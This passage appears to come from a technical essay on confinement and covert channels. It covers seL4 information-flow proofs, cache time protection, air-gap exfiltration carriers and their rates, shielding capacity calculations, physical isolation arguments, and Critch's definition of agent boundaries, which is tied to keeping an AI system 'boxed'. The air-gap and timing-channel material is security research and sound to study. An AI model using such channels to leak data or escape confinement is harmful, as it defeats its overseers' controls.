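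Murray and colleagues assumed that every program started after set-up is hostile, that all these programs cooperate, and that they know the code of the entire system. They proved a condition called nonleakage, which concerns two possible states of the machine. The states are identical in everything Paul's partition contains or may receive information from, and in the scheduler's own data, but they may differ in anything else, such as an income stored in Ruth's partition. Nonleakage requires that if the machine runs for the same number of steps from each state, Paul's partition ends up with the same contents in both cases. Paul can learn that Ruth's partition has had its turn, which he knows from the timetable anyway, but not what it did.

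The proof revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One involved capabilities, the tokens that give a program the right to use an object. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so the effect of deleting one depends on whether another partition still holds a copy. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the set-up to store a spare copy of every shared capability where no partition can reach it. Another channel came from interrupts, the signals that devices send to the processor. The set-up must disable all interrupts except the timer's, and programs must check their devices repeatedly instead.

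Other possible channels appeared where the kernel's specification left a choice open. If a program can observe the choice, the C code might base it on secret data and still satisfy the specification. The proof allows no open choices of this kind, and removing them took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

Lampson had doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel. This proof provides one for storage channels through anything the kernel reads. An overlooked channel makes some step of the proof fail, so an analyst no longer has to think of the channel first.

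### What it assumes

The result depends on several assumptions about the machine and its set-up:

- the compiler, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct;
- the hardware behaves as the formal model describes;
- devices cannot read or write memory directly, without going through the processor;
- partitions cannot communicate through external devices;
- the machine has one processor.

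Later work weakened the first assumption. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so the owner no longer has to trust the compiler.

The proof covers storage channels but not timing channels. Its model includes the ticks of the timer but not how long each instruction takes, and it treats everything a partition does between two ticks as a single step. Murray and colleagues named timing channels that certainly exist in seL4. For example, a program can make a system call just before its partition's turn ends, which makes the next partition start late. They argued that nobody can fully prevent timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that an owner can at best expect to reduce their capacity. They agreed with Moskowitz and Kang on timing.

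### Time protection

Many timing channels come from caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. If Ruth's program fills part of a cache, it pushes out some of Paul's data, and his next access to those data takes longer. Neither program has touched the other's memory. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, added a defence to an experimental version of seL4 that works in three ways:

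1. It divides the larger caches between the partitions.
2. It resets the state that it cannot divide, each time the processor switches from one partition to another.
3. It makes every switch take the same time.

The kernel divides a cache by controlling which pages of memory each partition gets. A page is the block in which the kernel hands out memory, and its address determines which part of the cache can hold it. Pages that can only go in the same part have the same "colour", and the kernel gives each partition different colours. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of places in the cache where any one item can go. On the Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested, the second-level (L2) cache holds 256 KiB and has w = 8, so 4 KiB pages give eight colours. The first-level (L1) data cache holds 32 KiB, also with w = 8, which gives only one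 colour, so the kernel cannot divide this cache and has to reset it instead.

The kernel's code also takes up cache space, so a program can signal through the cache by choosing which system calls to make. In one test, this channel carried 395 bits a second even though the programs' own memory was already divided. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each partition its own copy of the kernel.

Resetting a cache creates another channel, because the reset takes longer when the cache has more changed data to write back to memory. The kernel closes this channel by waiting a fixed time, long enough for the slowest possible switch, before it starts the next partition. Without the wait, the length of the switch alone carried 1.4 bits per use on an Arm processor.

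### Measurements before and after

Ge and colleagues wrote a sender and a receiver for each processor component and estimated the mutual information between the sender's inputs and the times the receiver measured. A finite sample gives an estimate above zero even if nothing leaks. To allow for this, they shuffled the measured times among the inputs, which destroys any real connection, and repeated the calculation 100 times. They counted a result as a leak only if it exceeded the range expected by chance.

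The table gives their results in thousandths of a bit per use, with the limit of the chance range in brackets.

| Component | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Cache of address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
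| Record of jump targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Record of past branches | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

After protection, ten of the twelve results were within the range expected by chance. The L2 cache on the Intel processor still leaked about a twentieth of a bit per use, and the result for the L1 instruction cache was slightly above that range.

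A result within the chance range does not show that a channel is closed. For the record of jump targets on the Arm processor, the limit was 73.5 thousandths of a bit, so a leak as large as the original leak of 7.5 thousandths could remain undetected. Ge and colleagues call any channel below one thousandth of a bit closed or negligible. The channel through the kernel's code measured 0.6 thousandths after protection, above the chance limit of 0.1. At 500 uses a second, that would be 0.3 bits a second, enough to leak a 128-bit key in about seven minutes if the estimate reflects a real leak.

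With this protection and half of the cache, most of the benchmark programs ran less than 1% slower on the Arm processor and less than 2% slower on the Intel one. Some ran faster, because other programs no longer pushed their data out of the cache. This weakens the argument that owners won't accept the sacrifices independence requires. However, the design prevents deliberate leaks only if one partition runs at a time, even on a chip with several cores. Partitions running together could signal by slowing each other's access to memory, and Ge and colleagues thought that closing this channel was probably impossible on the hardware of the time.

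### What the hardware did not allow

The Intel processor had no instruction for clearing only the two L1 caches. It could clear all its caches at once, but this took up to about half a millisecond, roughly 20 times as long as clearing L1 alone. The kernel instead loaded enough of its own data and instructions to push out the L1 caches' existing contents. That method works only if the processor replaces old contents as the kernel's designers assumed, and Intel had not documented the replacement rule.

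Ge and colleagues attributed the remaining L2 leak to the prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will need. Switching off the prefetcher reduced the leak from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the chance limit of 4.1.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that a later thesis by Ge found the same problem on an Intel-type platform and two Arm platforms. All three lacked instructions for resetting many of the components inside a core. Some of these components could not be switched off either, so no operating system could close the channels through them. The Sydney group that develops time protection therefore wants a new contract between hardware and software, under which the operating system can either divide or reset every piece of state that affects timing.

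### Attempts to prove the absence of timing channels

Ge and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the formal methods then available could not prove the complete elimination of timing channels in a non-trivial system. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) claimed that such a proof would be possible for hardware that satisfies the contract. The proof would not have to predict how long any memory access takes, because if everything that can affect Paul's timing is the same in two runs, his timing is the same too.

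Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, set out to build such a proof on seL4's existing information-flow proofs, which by then also covered 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. Sison reported in a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, that the proof for the kernel's abstract model and the work of extending it to the C code were both still in progress.

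One difficulty is that reading memory changes the cache, while many steps in the older proofs rely on a read changing nothing. The group first tried to make the model record every address that the kernel touches, but this caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, on top of those the group had already repaired. The C code also touches addresses that the abstract model does not mention. Liang explains in *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection* (2025) that, in general, proving that one program stays within its partition's addresses does not prove the same of another program that behaves identically. The group now aims to prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses.

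Hardware support has advanced further than the proof, at least on a research platform. In July 2026, Sison described a RISC-V system called Cheshire, developed with ETH Zürich, which has the features the older processors lacked. One instruction resets all the state inside a core and waits until a set time. The system can also divide its last-level cache into partitions of different sizes and clear each one separately. In September the group was still adding the necessary wait to the clearing of partitions.

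The length of any such wait must be based on a reliable figure for the slowest possible switch. In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) are working on worst-case times for the kernel on RISC-V, but their analysis still uses placeholder values for instruction times.

Complete isolation is also the easiest policy to prove, but many owners want data to flow one way, from a low-level partition to a high-level one. If the two share memory, the high-level program can signal to the low-level one just by reading that memory, because its reads change the cache and the low-level program can detect the change by timing its own reads. Sison reports that Varun Sethu, in a 2025 thesis, removed this channel by having the kernel copy the data between separate buffers at each switch. The copying added roughly 19–34% overhead per page.

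### Processor leaks and missing state

A proof can be sound even if the machine it describes leaks. One example is Spectre, a class of processor leaks that researchers disclosed in 2018. To save time, processors guess which instructions a program will need next and start on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program's registers and memory are unaffected. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, which another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

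In a model that contains only registers and memory, instructions that the processor discards have no effect, so a proof that secrets don't flow between these variables remains correct. Spectre leaks data through the cache, which the model omits. Spectre also lets an attacker use fragments of an honest program as the sender.

The prefetcher may be a smaller example of the same problem. Ge and colleagues had divided the L2 cache correctly as they understood it, but information still got through, probably because of state that the kernel could neither see nor reset. A finished proof of time protection would be exposed to the same risk. If the model left out a processor component that kept its state through the reset, the machine would leak even though the theorem was true.

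A proof can miss storage channels in this way too. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads and mistakenly fails to clear when it switches partitions. One program could leave a message in them for the next. This would be an obvious storage channel, but the proof might still hold, because the registers are not in the model. Formally, the mistake would violate the assumption that the hardware matches the model.

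Information theory can express what such a proof guarantees. Let S be Ruth's secret, M everything Paul can observe that the model includes, and U everything he can observe that it omits. The information he gets about the secret is then

I(S; M, U) = I(S; M) + I(S; U | M),

where the last term is what U tells someone who already knows M. If the secret is independent of everything else at the start, the proof makes the first term exactly zero. This is stronger than a low measurement, because no code, amount of repetition or combination of modelled channels can get anything through. But the proof places no limit on the second term, which could be as large as the entire secret. "Zero" therefore means that no information flows among the variables in the model. Adding the caches and the clock to the model moves them from U to M, but the electricity that the processor draws is still in U.

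## Whether any physical system is isolated

A processor's power draw is one of many physical effects that a model of a kernel can leave out. An owner can try to deal with all of them at once by putting the confined computer in its own room with no network connection, which security engineers call an air gap. Some channels can survive this separation. *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016) defines them as unintentional communication channels between systems that are physically and electronically isolated from each other.

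During the Second World War, Bell Labs engineers warned the US Army Signal Corps that its encryption machines gave off readable signals. When the Signal Corps asked for proof, the engineers recorded signals for about an hour from a New York building about 80 feet (24 metres) across the street from a Signal Corps code centre. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text that the centre was encrypting. Nobody had tampered with the machines, so this was a side channel.

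### Machines that share no wire

In later experiments, researchers installed a program on an isolated computer to signal deliberately to a nearby receiver. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods by how long each takes to send 256 bits. The table shows one example for each carrier.

| Carrier | What the program controls | Distance | Time to send 256 bits |
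|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | Graphics card | 1–7 m | Under 1 second |
| Magnetic field | Processor | 1–1.5 m | 6 seconds |
| Sound | Loudspeaker | Over 8 m | 2–20 seconds |
| Light | Hard-disk indicator lamp | Over 30 m | 10–100 seconds |
| Electric current | Power consumption | Length of the power line | 30–300 seconds |
| Vibration | Cooling fan | Over 2 m | Over 512 seconds |
| Heat | Processor temperature | Up to 0.4 m | 32–256 hours |

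These figures are for good conditions. Park and colleagues assume that the hostile program is already on the isolated computer and that nothing interferes with the signal. They add that real transmission is often considerably slower because the attacker has to avoid people, keep a clear line of sight and cope with local radio noise.

Heat is by far the slowest carrier, at no more than eight bits an hour, but it needs no extra hardware because computers already contain temperature sensors. At eight bits an hour, the tax program could still send the woman's four-bit income bracket in half an hour.

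Side channels can reach further. Carrara describes how van Eck reconstructed the picture on a cathode-ray monitor in 1985 from the radio waves it gave off. This worked from a kilometre away if the monitor had a plastic case, and from up to 200 metres if it had a metal one. Twenty years later, Kuhn did the same with flat screens from up to 10 metres. Other researchers read 18-point text from a screen's reflection in a teapot 10 metres away, and extended the range to 30 metres with telescopic lenses. Genkin and colleagues recovered a private encryption key from the noise of a computer at work, using a mobile phone 30 centimetres away or a parabolic microphone more than four metres away.

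A screen is an easy target partly because it redraws its picture many times a second. An eavesdropper therefore receives the same message repeatedly, as with a repetition code, and can average out much of the noise.

### Signals that travel inwards

Physical effects can also carry information into an isolated computer. Carrara reports that Mirsky and colleagues used an Internet-connected air-conditioning system to warm and cool a room of isolated machines. A program on those machines read the temperature changes as commands, at 40 bits an hour.

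That method needs an accomplice program inside, but other attacks do not. A sensor converts a physical quantity such as temperature or pressure into an electrical one, and an attacker can disturb the conversion with a signal from outside. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the conversion fundamentally cannot be authenticated. A digital signature could prove that a reading came from a certain sensor, but not that the sensor measured the right thing.

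Something outside a system can affect it without a sender. For example, a particle of cosmic radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

### What shielding does to capacity

The owner can surround the computer with metal to weaken the signals it gives off. Shannon's formula for a continuous signal, which Moskowitz and Kang quote, shows how much this helps:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N).

Here W is the signal's bandwidth, the width of the frequency range it occupies, in hertz. P is the signal's average power at the receiver, and N is the noise power there. The formula assumes white noise, which is equally strong at every frequency in the band.

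Suppose a signal has a bandwidth of 1 kHz and arrives exactly as strong as the noise, so P/N = 1. The capacity is 1,000 × log₂ 2, or 1,000 bits a second. The owner then adds 60 decibels of shielding. Every 10 decibels divide the power by ten, so P/N falls to one millionth. The capacity is now

1,000 × log₂(1.000001) ≈ 0.0014 bits a second,

and a 128-bit key that took about an eighth of a second to leak now takes about a day.

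When P/N is small, the formula is close to C ≈ 1.44 W P/N, so each further 10 decibels of shielding cuts the capacity by a factor of ten. This agrees with the square rule for weak channels, because a signal's power is proportional to the square of its amplitude. But if the signal starts a million times stronger than the noise, the same 60 decibels only cut the capacity from about 19,900 bits a second to 1,000. Designers therefore have to choose shielding for the strongest signal the computer might send and the most sensitive place where someone might listen.

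Buyers can get rooms with much more than 60 decibels of shielding. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, rooms built to a US National Security Agency specification are shielded on all six sides and can weaken radio signals by 100 decibels at frequencies up to 10 GHz. In the example, 100 decibels of shielding would increase the time needed to leak the key to about 28 years.

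However, the protection depends on the frequency. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, lists 100 decibels of shielding for magnetic fields at 100 kHz, but only 56 at 14 kHz and 20 at 1 kHz. With 20 decibels, the channel in the example would still carry about 14 bits a second and leak the key in nine seconds. Low-frequency magnetic signals are therefore a natural choice for an attacker facing a metal room, and Park and colleagues report that they can pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

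A working computer also needs openings. Carrara notes that the sound of a processor typically escapes through the vents, which the owner cannot cover without overheating the machine. Bell Labs had the same problem when it modified one of the Signal Corps' encryption machines. To contain the signals, Bell Labs had to enclose the machine almost completely, which trapped heat and made the machine hard to operate and repair. The Signal Corps rejected the design and instead told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across.

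Distance is still a common defence. Carrara describes a government scheme that assigns each location to a zone based on how close an eavesdropper could get, and each device to a zone based on how far its signals travel. A device may operate only where its signals would fade before they reached an eavesdropper. Distance works especially well against magnetic signals, whose strength falls with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth of its strength, a drop of about 18 decibels, compared with 6 decibels for a radio wave that spreads freely.

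*Soft Tempest*, a paper on controlling electromagnetic leaks with software, put the cost of electromagnetic security to NATO countries at billions of dollars a year. Even so, walls and distance only divide a signal's power by a finite number, so no amount of either makes P exactly zero, and neither stops gravity.

### A gram of matter near Sirius

In 1914, the French mathematician Émile Borel considered the effect of moving a gram of matter by one centimetre, far outside the solar system. This would change the gravitational field on Earth by an extremely small amount, but Borel concluded that well within a second of that change, the molecules of a gas on Earth would be following completely different paths.

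A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the gram is as far away as the star Sirius, about 8.6 light-years, and the gas is ordinary air:

1. In the time between two collisions, the change in gravity turns a molecule's path, relative to its neighbours, by an angle of about 10⁻¹⁰² radians.
2. A molecule of air travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions. A small error in its direction therefore makes it hit the next molecule slightly off the original spot, and because the molecules are round, it bounces off with an error about 200 times as large.
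3. After n collisions the error is about 200ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰² radians. It becomes as large as the angles themselves when n is about 44.
4. Each molecule collides about seven billion times a second, so 44 collisions take about six or seven nanoseconds.

The British physicist Michael Berry later did a similar calculation for a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. The rough method above gives about 60 collisions. The initial disturbance is more than 10³⁵ times smaller than Borel's, but the error grows so quickly that about 16 more collisions are enough to offset this.

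Both calculations treat molecules as hard balls that follow exact paths. Real molecules obey quantum mechanics and have no exact paths, and an angle of 10⁻¹⁰² radians is far smaller than the uncertainty in their motion. The calculations therefore show how sensitive a gas is to its surroundings but do not describe a change that anyone could observe.

### Why ordinary objects behave as if isolated

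Elga (2005), in *Isolation and folk physics*, explains why people can treat most objects as approximately isolated from most of their surroundings. This may seem surprising if a gas on Earth responds to a gram of matter near Sirius, because such sensitivity might appear to make prediction impossible.

Elga's first example is a rock on a desk. Because of gravity, the exact paths of its molecules depend on what is happening in the next room, but its visible behaviour does not. Elga gives two reasons. First, distant objects exert forces on the rock that are either tiny or nearly constant. Nuclear forces hardly reach beyond the atom, few large objects nearby carry a strong electric charge, and the masses around the Earth do not move quickly enough to change gravity much. The second reason is statistical. Very few of the states that the rock's molecules might be in would let such a tiny difference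 in force move the whole rock.

Elga's argument that the rock is isolated applies to the weak influences that surround an object all the time. A stronger influence, such as a supernova on the far side of the Earth, would still disturb the rock. A person determined to signal through the rock may also be able to produce a stronger influence, for example by hitting the desk.

Other objects, which Elga calls detector-like, are sensitive to small influences, but only of particular kinds. A good light detector can respond to a single photon but not to sound, and a seismometer responds to ground vibrations but not to light. One of Elga's examples is a spying device that listens to a distant room by bouncing a laser off the window. An eavesdropper tries to build a detector-like object that responds to the sender's signal and to as little else as possible.

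Elga's most extreme example, the Brownian amplifier, is sensitive to almost everything. A speck of dust floats in a sealed glass container, where air molecules knock it about. Every ten minutes the device whistles if the speck last moved left and beeps if it last moved right. Moving a one-pound rock on the Moon by a foot would very soon cause the device to produce a completely different series of sounds.

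Nobody could use the amplifier to read messages from the Moon, despite its sensitivity. Elga imagines a gambler who bets on the next sound. To make money in the long run, she needs a rule such as "bet on a beep if the last sound was a beep", or "bet on a beep if the euro has just risen". If the laws of physics are deterministic, a successful rule exists, but it would have to specify the position of nearly every piece of matter for miles around and the path of every air molecule in the container. For any condition that a person could check, about half the sounds that follow will be beeps.

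Elga explains the even split by comparing the device to a dartboard covered in a very fine black-and-white chequered pattern. No player can aim precisely enough to favour one colour, so about half the darts land on black. In the amplifier, states that lead to a beep and states that lead to a whistle are mixed together just as finely. Moving the moon rock changes the amplifier's exact state but hardly affects the odds of a beep.

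### From coupling to a channel

A coupling is any physical influence of one system on another, whether or not it can carry a message. Borel's argument supports the claim that practically everything is coupled to everything else within reach of its gravity. This doesn't mean that everything leaks information, because a channel also needs a sender who can vary the influence and a receiver who can tell the variations apart.

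The moon rock meets the first requirement, since someone could move it, but not the second. Let X be the position of the rock, left or right with equal probability, and Y the next sound after the change has had its effect. Let Z be the exact state of everything else that matters. If physics is deterministic, someone who knew Z could work out which sound would follow from each position. The two positions would lead to different sounds about half the time, so

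I(X;Y|Z) ≈ 0.5 bits,

while for a listener who doesn't know Z,

I(X;Y) ≈ 0.

Millen's two-state machine has the same structure, with Ann's commands in place of Z, but Paul might well find out about those commands, whereas no person could measure Z.

Elga's argument doesn't prove that I(X;Y) is exactly zero. Moving the rock might change the odds of a beep very slightly, and any change would make the capacity greater than zero. Suppose the chance of a beep is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁰ with the rock in one position and 1/2 − 10⁻¹⁰ with it in the other. The weak-channel formula then gives about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ bits per sound. At one sound every ten minutes, the listener would receive about 0.00002 bits in 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, so a designer can ignore such a channel without having proved that it is closed.

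A system that looks random to one observer may be a usable channel for another with better instruments. Elga notes that the initial speeds of a roulette wheel and ball give significant information about which quarter of the wheel the ball will land in. In the 1970s, most people in a casino could do no better than treat the wheel as random, but some gamblers tried to use this information against casinos in Las Vegas. An owner who relies on disorder to hide a signal therefore has to consider what an attacker can measure, both now and in the future.

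A chaotic medium does not necessarily scramble a signal either. The air molecules that make the Brownian amplifier unreadable also carry speech across a room. A voice pushes enormous numbers of molecules in the same direction, and although collisions randomise each molecule's path, they do not destroy the average movement. A sender can get a signal through by changing something that survives the averaging, such as the air pressure, by more than the noise.

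### Correlation without a signal

Two systems can also share information even when neither can send any to the other. Suppose Ruth and Paul each receive a sealed envelope containing a copy of the same random bit and then travel to opposite ends of the country. When Ruth opens hers, she learns what is in Paul's. The mutual information between the two envelopes is one bit, but she can't use them to send him a message, because she can't choose what hers contains.

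Quantum mechanics allows a stronger kind of correlation. Two particles can be entangled, which means that describing each particle separately cannot capture their joint state. One example is the singlet state of two electrons. Ruth measures the spin of one electron along a direction she chooses, and gets "up" or "down" with equal probability. If Paul measures the other electron along the same direction, he always gets the opposite result. If his direction is at an angle θ to hers, he gets the opposite result with probability cos²(θ/2).

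Unlike the bit in the envelope, the direction is something Ruth can choose, so she might hope to send a message through it. To see whether she can, add up the two ways in which Paul can get "up":

P(Paul gets "up") = ½ cos²(θ/2) + ½ sin²(θ/2) = ½.

The angle cancels out, so Paul gets "up" half the time whichever direction Ruth chooses, and also if she measures nothing. The capacity of the channel from her choice to his result is exactly zero, even though their results share one bit of mutual information when they measure in the same direction. Noninterference holds here by physical law, without a wall between Ruth and Paul.

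Ruth's choice does affect how often the two results agree, so Paul could learn something about her choice by comparing a long list of her results with his own. But she would have to send him her list by ordinary means. As with the outputs of Browne's system, the pattern appears only when someone sees all the parts together.

### Before light can arrive

Relativity gives another case of exact zero. No signal travels faster than light, so nothing Ruth does can affect what Paul observes until light could have travelled from her to him. If they are a distance d apart, the capacity from her action to his observations is zero for a time

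t = d/c,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Elga's example is that nothing happening on the surface of the Sun now can make any difference to what a rock on Earth does in the next ten seconds, because light from the Sun takes over eight minutes to arrive.

This guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill, the number of repetitions or a complete list of channels. It covers gravity as well as light, so the gas in Borel's example does not respond to the gram near Sirius for 8.6 years. On Earth, however, the guarantee lasts only a moment. Light could cross the planet's diameter in about a twentieth of a second and reach a receiver three metres away in a hundredth of a microsecond. A confined computer would have to finish its work, and the owner would have to destroy every trace of the secret, within that time. After that, relativity allows influences of any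 strength.

The guarantee also rules out only new signals. Physical separation cannot remove information that Ruth and Paul already share. They may have identical envelopes, for example, or Paul may have learned Ruth's plans the day before.

### Limited time and power

Once light has had time to travel from a system to an observer, the system's owner can usually only limit the total amount of information that leaks. A channel with steady noise can carry at most CT bits in T seconds, where C is the channel's capacity in bits per second.

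Power sets a limit too. A sender might try to compensate for a weak signal by spreading it over a wider range of frequencies, but a receiver that listens to a wider range also picks up more noise. If N₀ is the noise power per hertz, then N = N₀W, and as W grows the capacity approaches

P/(N₀ ln 2).

At most E/(N₀ ln 2) bits can therefore leak in a time T, where E = PT is the energy that reaches the receiver. A finite amount of energy can carry only a finite amount of information through noise, however the sender encodes it.

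An attacker needs to receive very little energy to learn a secret. In a radio receiver at room temperature, thermal noise is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz, so each bit requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 128-bit key requires about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy of one photon of green light. Any working computer gives off far more. The owner is safe only if almost none of the energy that the program can control reaches the receiver, or if the noise there is much stronger than the thermal minimum.

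With enough shielding, the limit on time becomes useful. If the tax program runs for an hour and its signal, as before, has a bandwidth of 1 kHz and starts out as strong as the noise, it can leak up to 5.2 bits through 60 decibels of shielding. That is more than the four bits of the woman's income bracket. Through 100 decibels, it can leak at most about 0.0005 bits.

Without any leak, the company would guess the right bracket one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far a given amount of mutual information can shift probabilities, implies that a leak of 0.0005 bits could raise this to 7.6% at most. This limit applies to one hour on this one channel. If the woman ran the program for an hour every day for a year and her bracket stayed the same, the total leak could reach about 0.19 bits.

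## Agent boundaries defined by information flow

Whoever designs the boundary around a confined computer decides what may cross it. A living cell also has a boundary, but nobody has listed its permitted inputs and outputs. Some researchers therefore define the boundary of a living thing, or of any agent, by how information flows between it and its surroundings. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposes one such definition, which is close to the idea of confinement. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) lists eight problems that he hopes a definition will help with, including how to keep an AI system in a "box" so that it can affect the outside world only through specific, restricted outputs.

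### Markov blankets

Critch's definition builds on the Markov blanket, which Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about networks of variables. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, give the condition as

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b),

where z stands for the variables inside, b for the blanket and s for everything else. For someone who knows the blanket, the outside reveals nothing more about the inside, so I(S;Z|B) = 0. Suppose a boiler switches on whenever an outdoor thermometer reads below 10 degrees. The weather helps to predict whether the boiler is on, but not for someone who can already see the thermometer.

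The neuroscientist Karl Friston made the Markov blanket central to a theory of living systems, the free energy principle. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a critique by Jelle Bruineberg and others, argues that this literature persistently confuses two uses of the term. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a tool for drawing inferences from a model. Friston's followers also treat it as the physical boundary between an agent and its environment, which is a much stronger claim.

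*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) raises two technical difficulties with the Markov blanket condition. The condition is symmetric, so it can't distinguish an agent's perceptions from its actions. It also compares variables at a single moment, which rules out some ordinary memories. If a woman remembers a house she visited years ago, her memory and the house share information, even if nothing at her skin or eyes reflects the house today. A strict Markov blanket at her skin would not allow this.

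### Critch's definition

Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with three properties. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the viscera, from everything else. The boundary has active features, which carry influence outwards, and passive features, which carry it inwards. The boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all these properties going.

The mathematical version takes four steps:

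1. Treat the world as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state in steps of time. The chance of each next state depends only on the present state, not on how the world got there.
2. Divide the world's state into the environment E, the boundary B and the viscera V.
3. Divide the boundary into a passive part P, controlled mainly by the environment, and an active part A, controlled mainly by the viscera. These correspond to perceptions and actions.
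4. Check that V, A, P and E together describe the whole world, with nothing left out and nothing counted twice.

For a person, V might be the state of the brain, P the state of the eyes and A the state of the muscles. The four parts need not be separate regions of space. Critch acknowledges that the model ignores relativity and quantum mechanics, but does not think this makes it useless.

Scott Garrabrant, who also works on the theory of agents, objected to the third step in a comment on the post. He doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs naturally to one side. Skin temperature, for example, depends on both blood flow and the weather. Critch replied that one could calculate how much the viscera and the environment each control a feature, and assign it to whichever controls it more. Garrabrant preferred to let the active and passive parts overlap.

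### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch requires only approximate separation, so the definition needs a measure of how far a system falls short. It uses two. With a prime marking the next time step, they are

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E),

where Agg combines the values from all the time steps into one number.

Infiltration measures how much the environment reveals about the next state of the viscera and active boundary to someone who already knows the current viscera and the whole current boundary. If light reaches a person's eyes at one step and the eyes affect the brain at the next, there is no infiltration, because the current boundary already includes what the eyes received. A magnetic pulse that changed the brain directly would be infiltration. Exfiltration measures the same thing in the other direction. A person's thoughts can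 affect the world through speech without exfiltration, but if they affect it through a brain scanner, that is exfiltration because the scanner bypasses the muscles.

Both formulas compare one step with the next and treat the two directions separately, which avoids the difficulties that Rosas and colleagues found. The woman's old memory is already part of V, so keeping it for another step adds no infiltration. Ruth and Paul's identical envelopes, one inside the boundary and one outside, would cause no infiltration or exfiltration while closed.

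If both measures are zero, Critch calls the result a perfect information boundary. Real agents fall short of this. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account, Chipmonk gives viruses as an example of infiltration and the brain's electrical fields as an example of exfiltration, and adds that people actively try to reduce such leaks. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, also treats separation as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 (full coupling) to 1 (full separation).

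### The decision rule

The last part of Critch's definition concerns a decision rule, which takes the current viscera and boundary (V, A, P) and gives the probability of each possible next state of the viscera and active boundary (V′, A′). The rule does not take the environment (E) as an input, though in the real world those probabilities may also depend on E.

A decision rule can therefore be exactly right only if the environment E provides no further information about V′ and A′ once V, A and P are known, that is, only if infiltration is zero.

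Information theory gives a more precise result if the error of a rule is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, one of the measures Critch suggests. This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe what happens when using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. At each step,

error of the rule = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P) + D,

where D is zero for the best possible rule and positive for any other. Improving the rule can remove D but not the first term, which is the infiltration at that step.

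For example, suppose a hidden bit in the environment is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of V, A and P. An agent moves left 90% of the time if the bit is 0, and right 90% of the time if it is 1. Someone who can't see the bit can only give each direction a 50% chance. The error is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits per step, and all of it is infiltration.

Critch stresses that the error measures only how well the rule predicts what the system does, so a rule could describe a terrible chess player perfectly. To survive in Critch's sense, the system must act in ways that keep the rule approximately true, which includes keeping its boundary intact. The environment has a matching "situation rule", which predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E and can be exact only when exfiltration is zero.

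Infiltration isn't always harmful. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Information crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch would not call this a violation if Bailey opened it by following its own decision rule.

### Exfiltration as Lampson's leak

Critch's post does not work out how these measures relate to covert channels, but the definitions are similar enough to compare. The confined tax program and its data correspond to the viscera, its permitted output to the active boundary, its permitted input to the passive boundary, and the software company to part of the environment. If the program signals the woman's income by varying the load on the disk, information reaches the company without passing through the permitted output, so the leak is both exfiltration in Critch's sense and a covert channel in Lampson's.

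Infiltration is the same fault in the opposite direction. It affects the accounts program that prints a cheque in response to a covert signal from outside, and the isolated computer that receives commands through the air conditioning.

The match is not complete, because neither measure restricts what passes through the proper part of the boundary. If the bill belongs to the active boundary, the tax program can encode the woman's income in the price without any exfiltration, although Lampson counted this as a leak. Inputs have the same gap. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* pointed out that knowing an agent can be hijacked only through its expected inputs does not help much. For example, a person who hears and believes a convincing lie has not been infiltrated, because hearing is an expected input.

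### Actual flow and capacity

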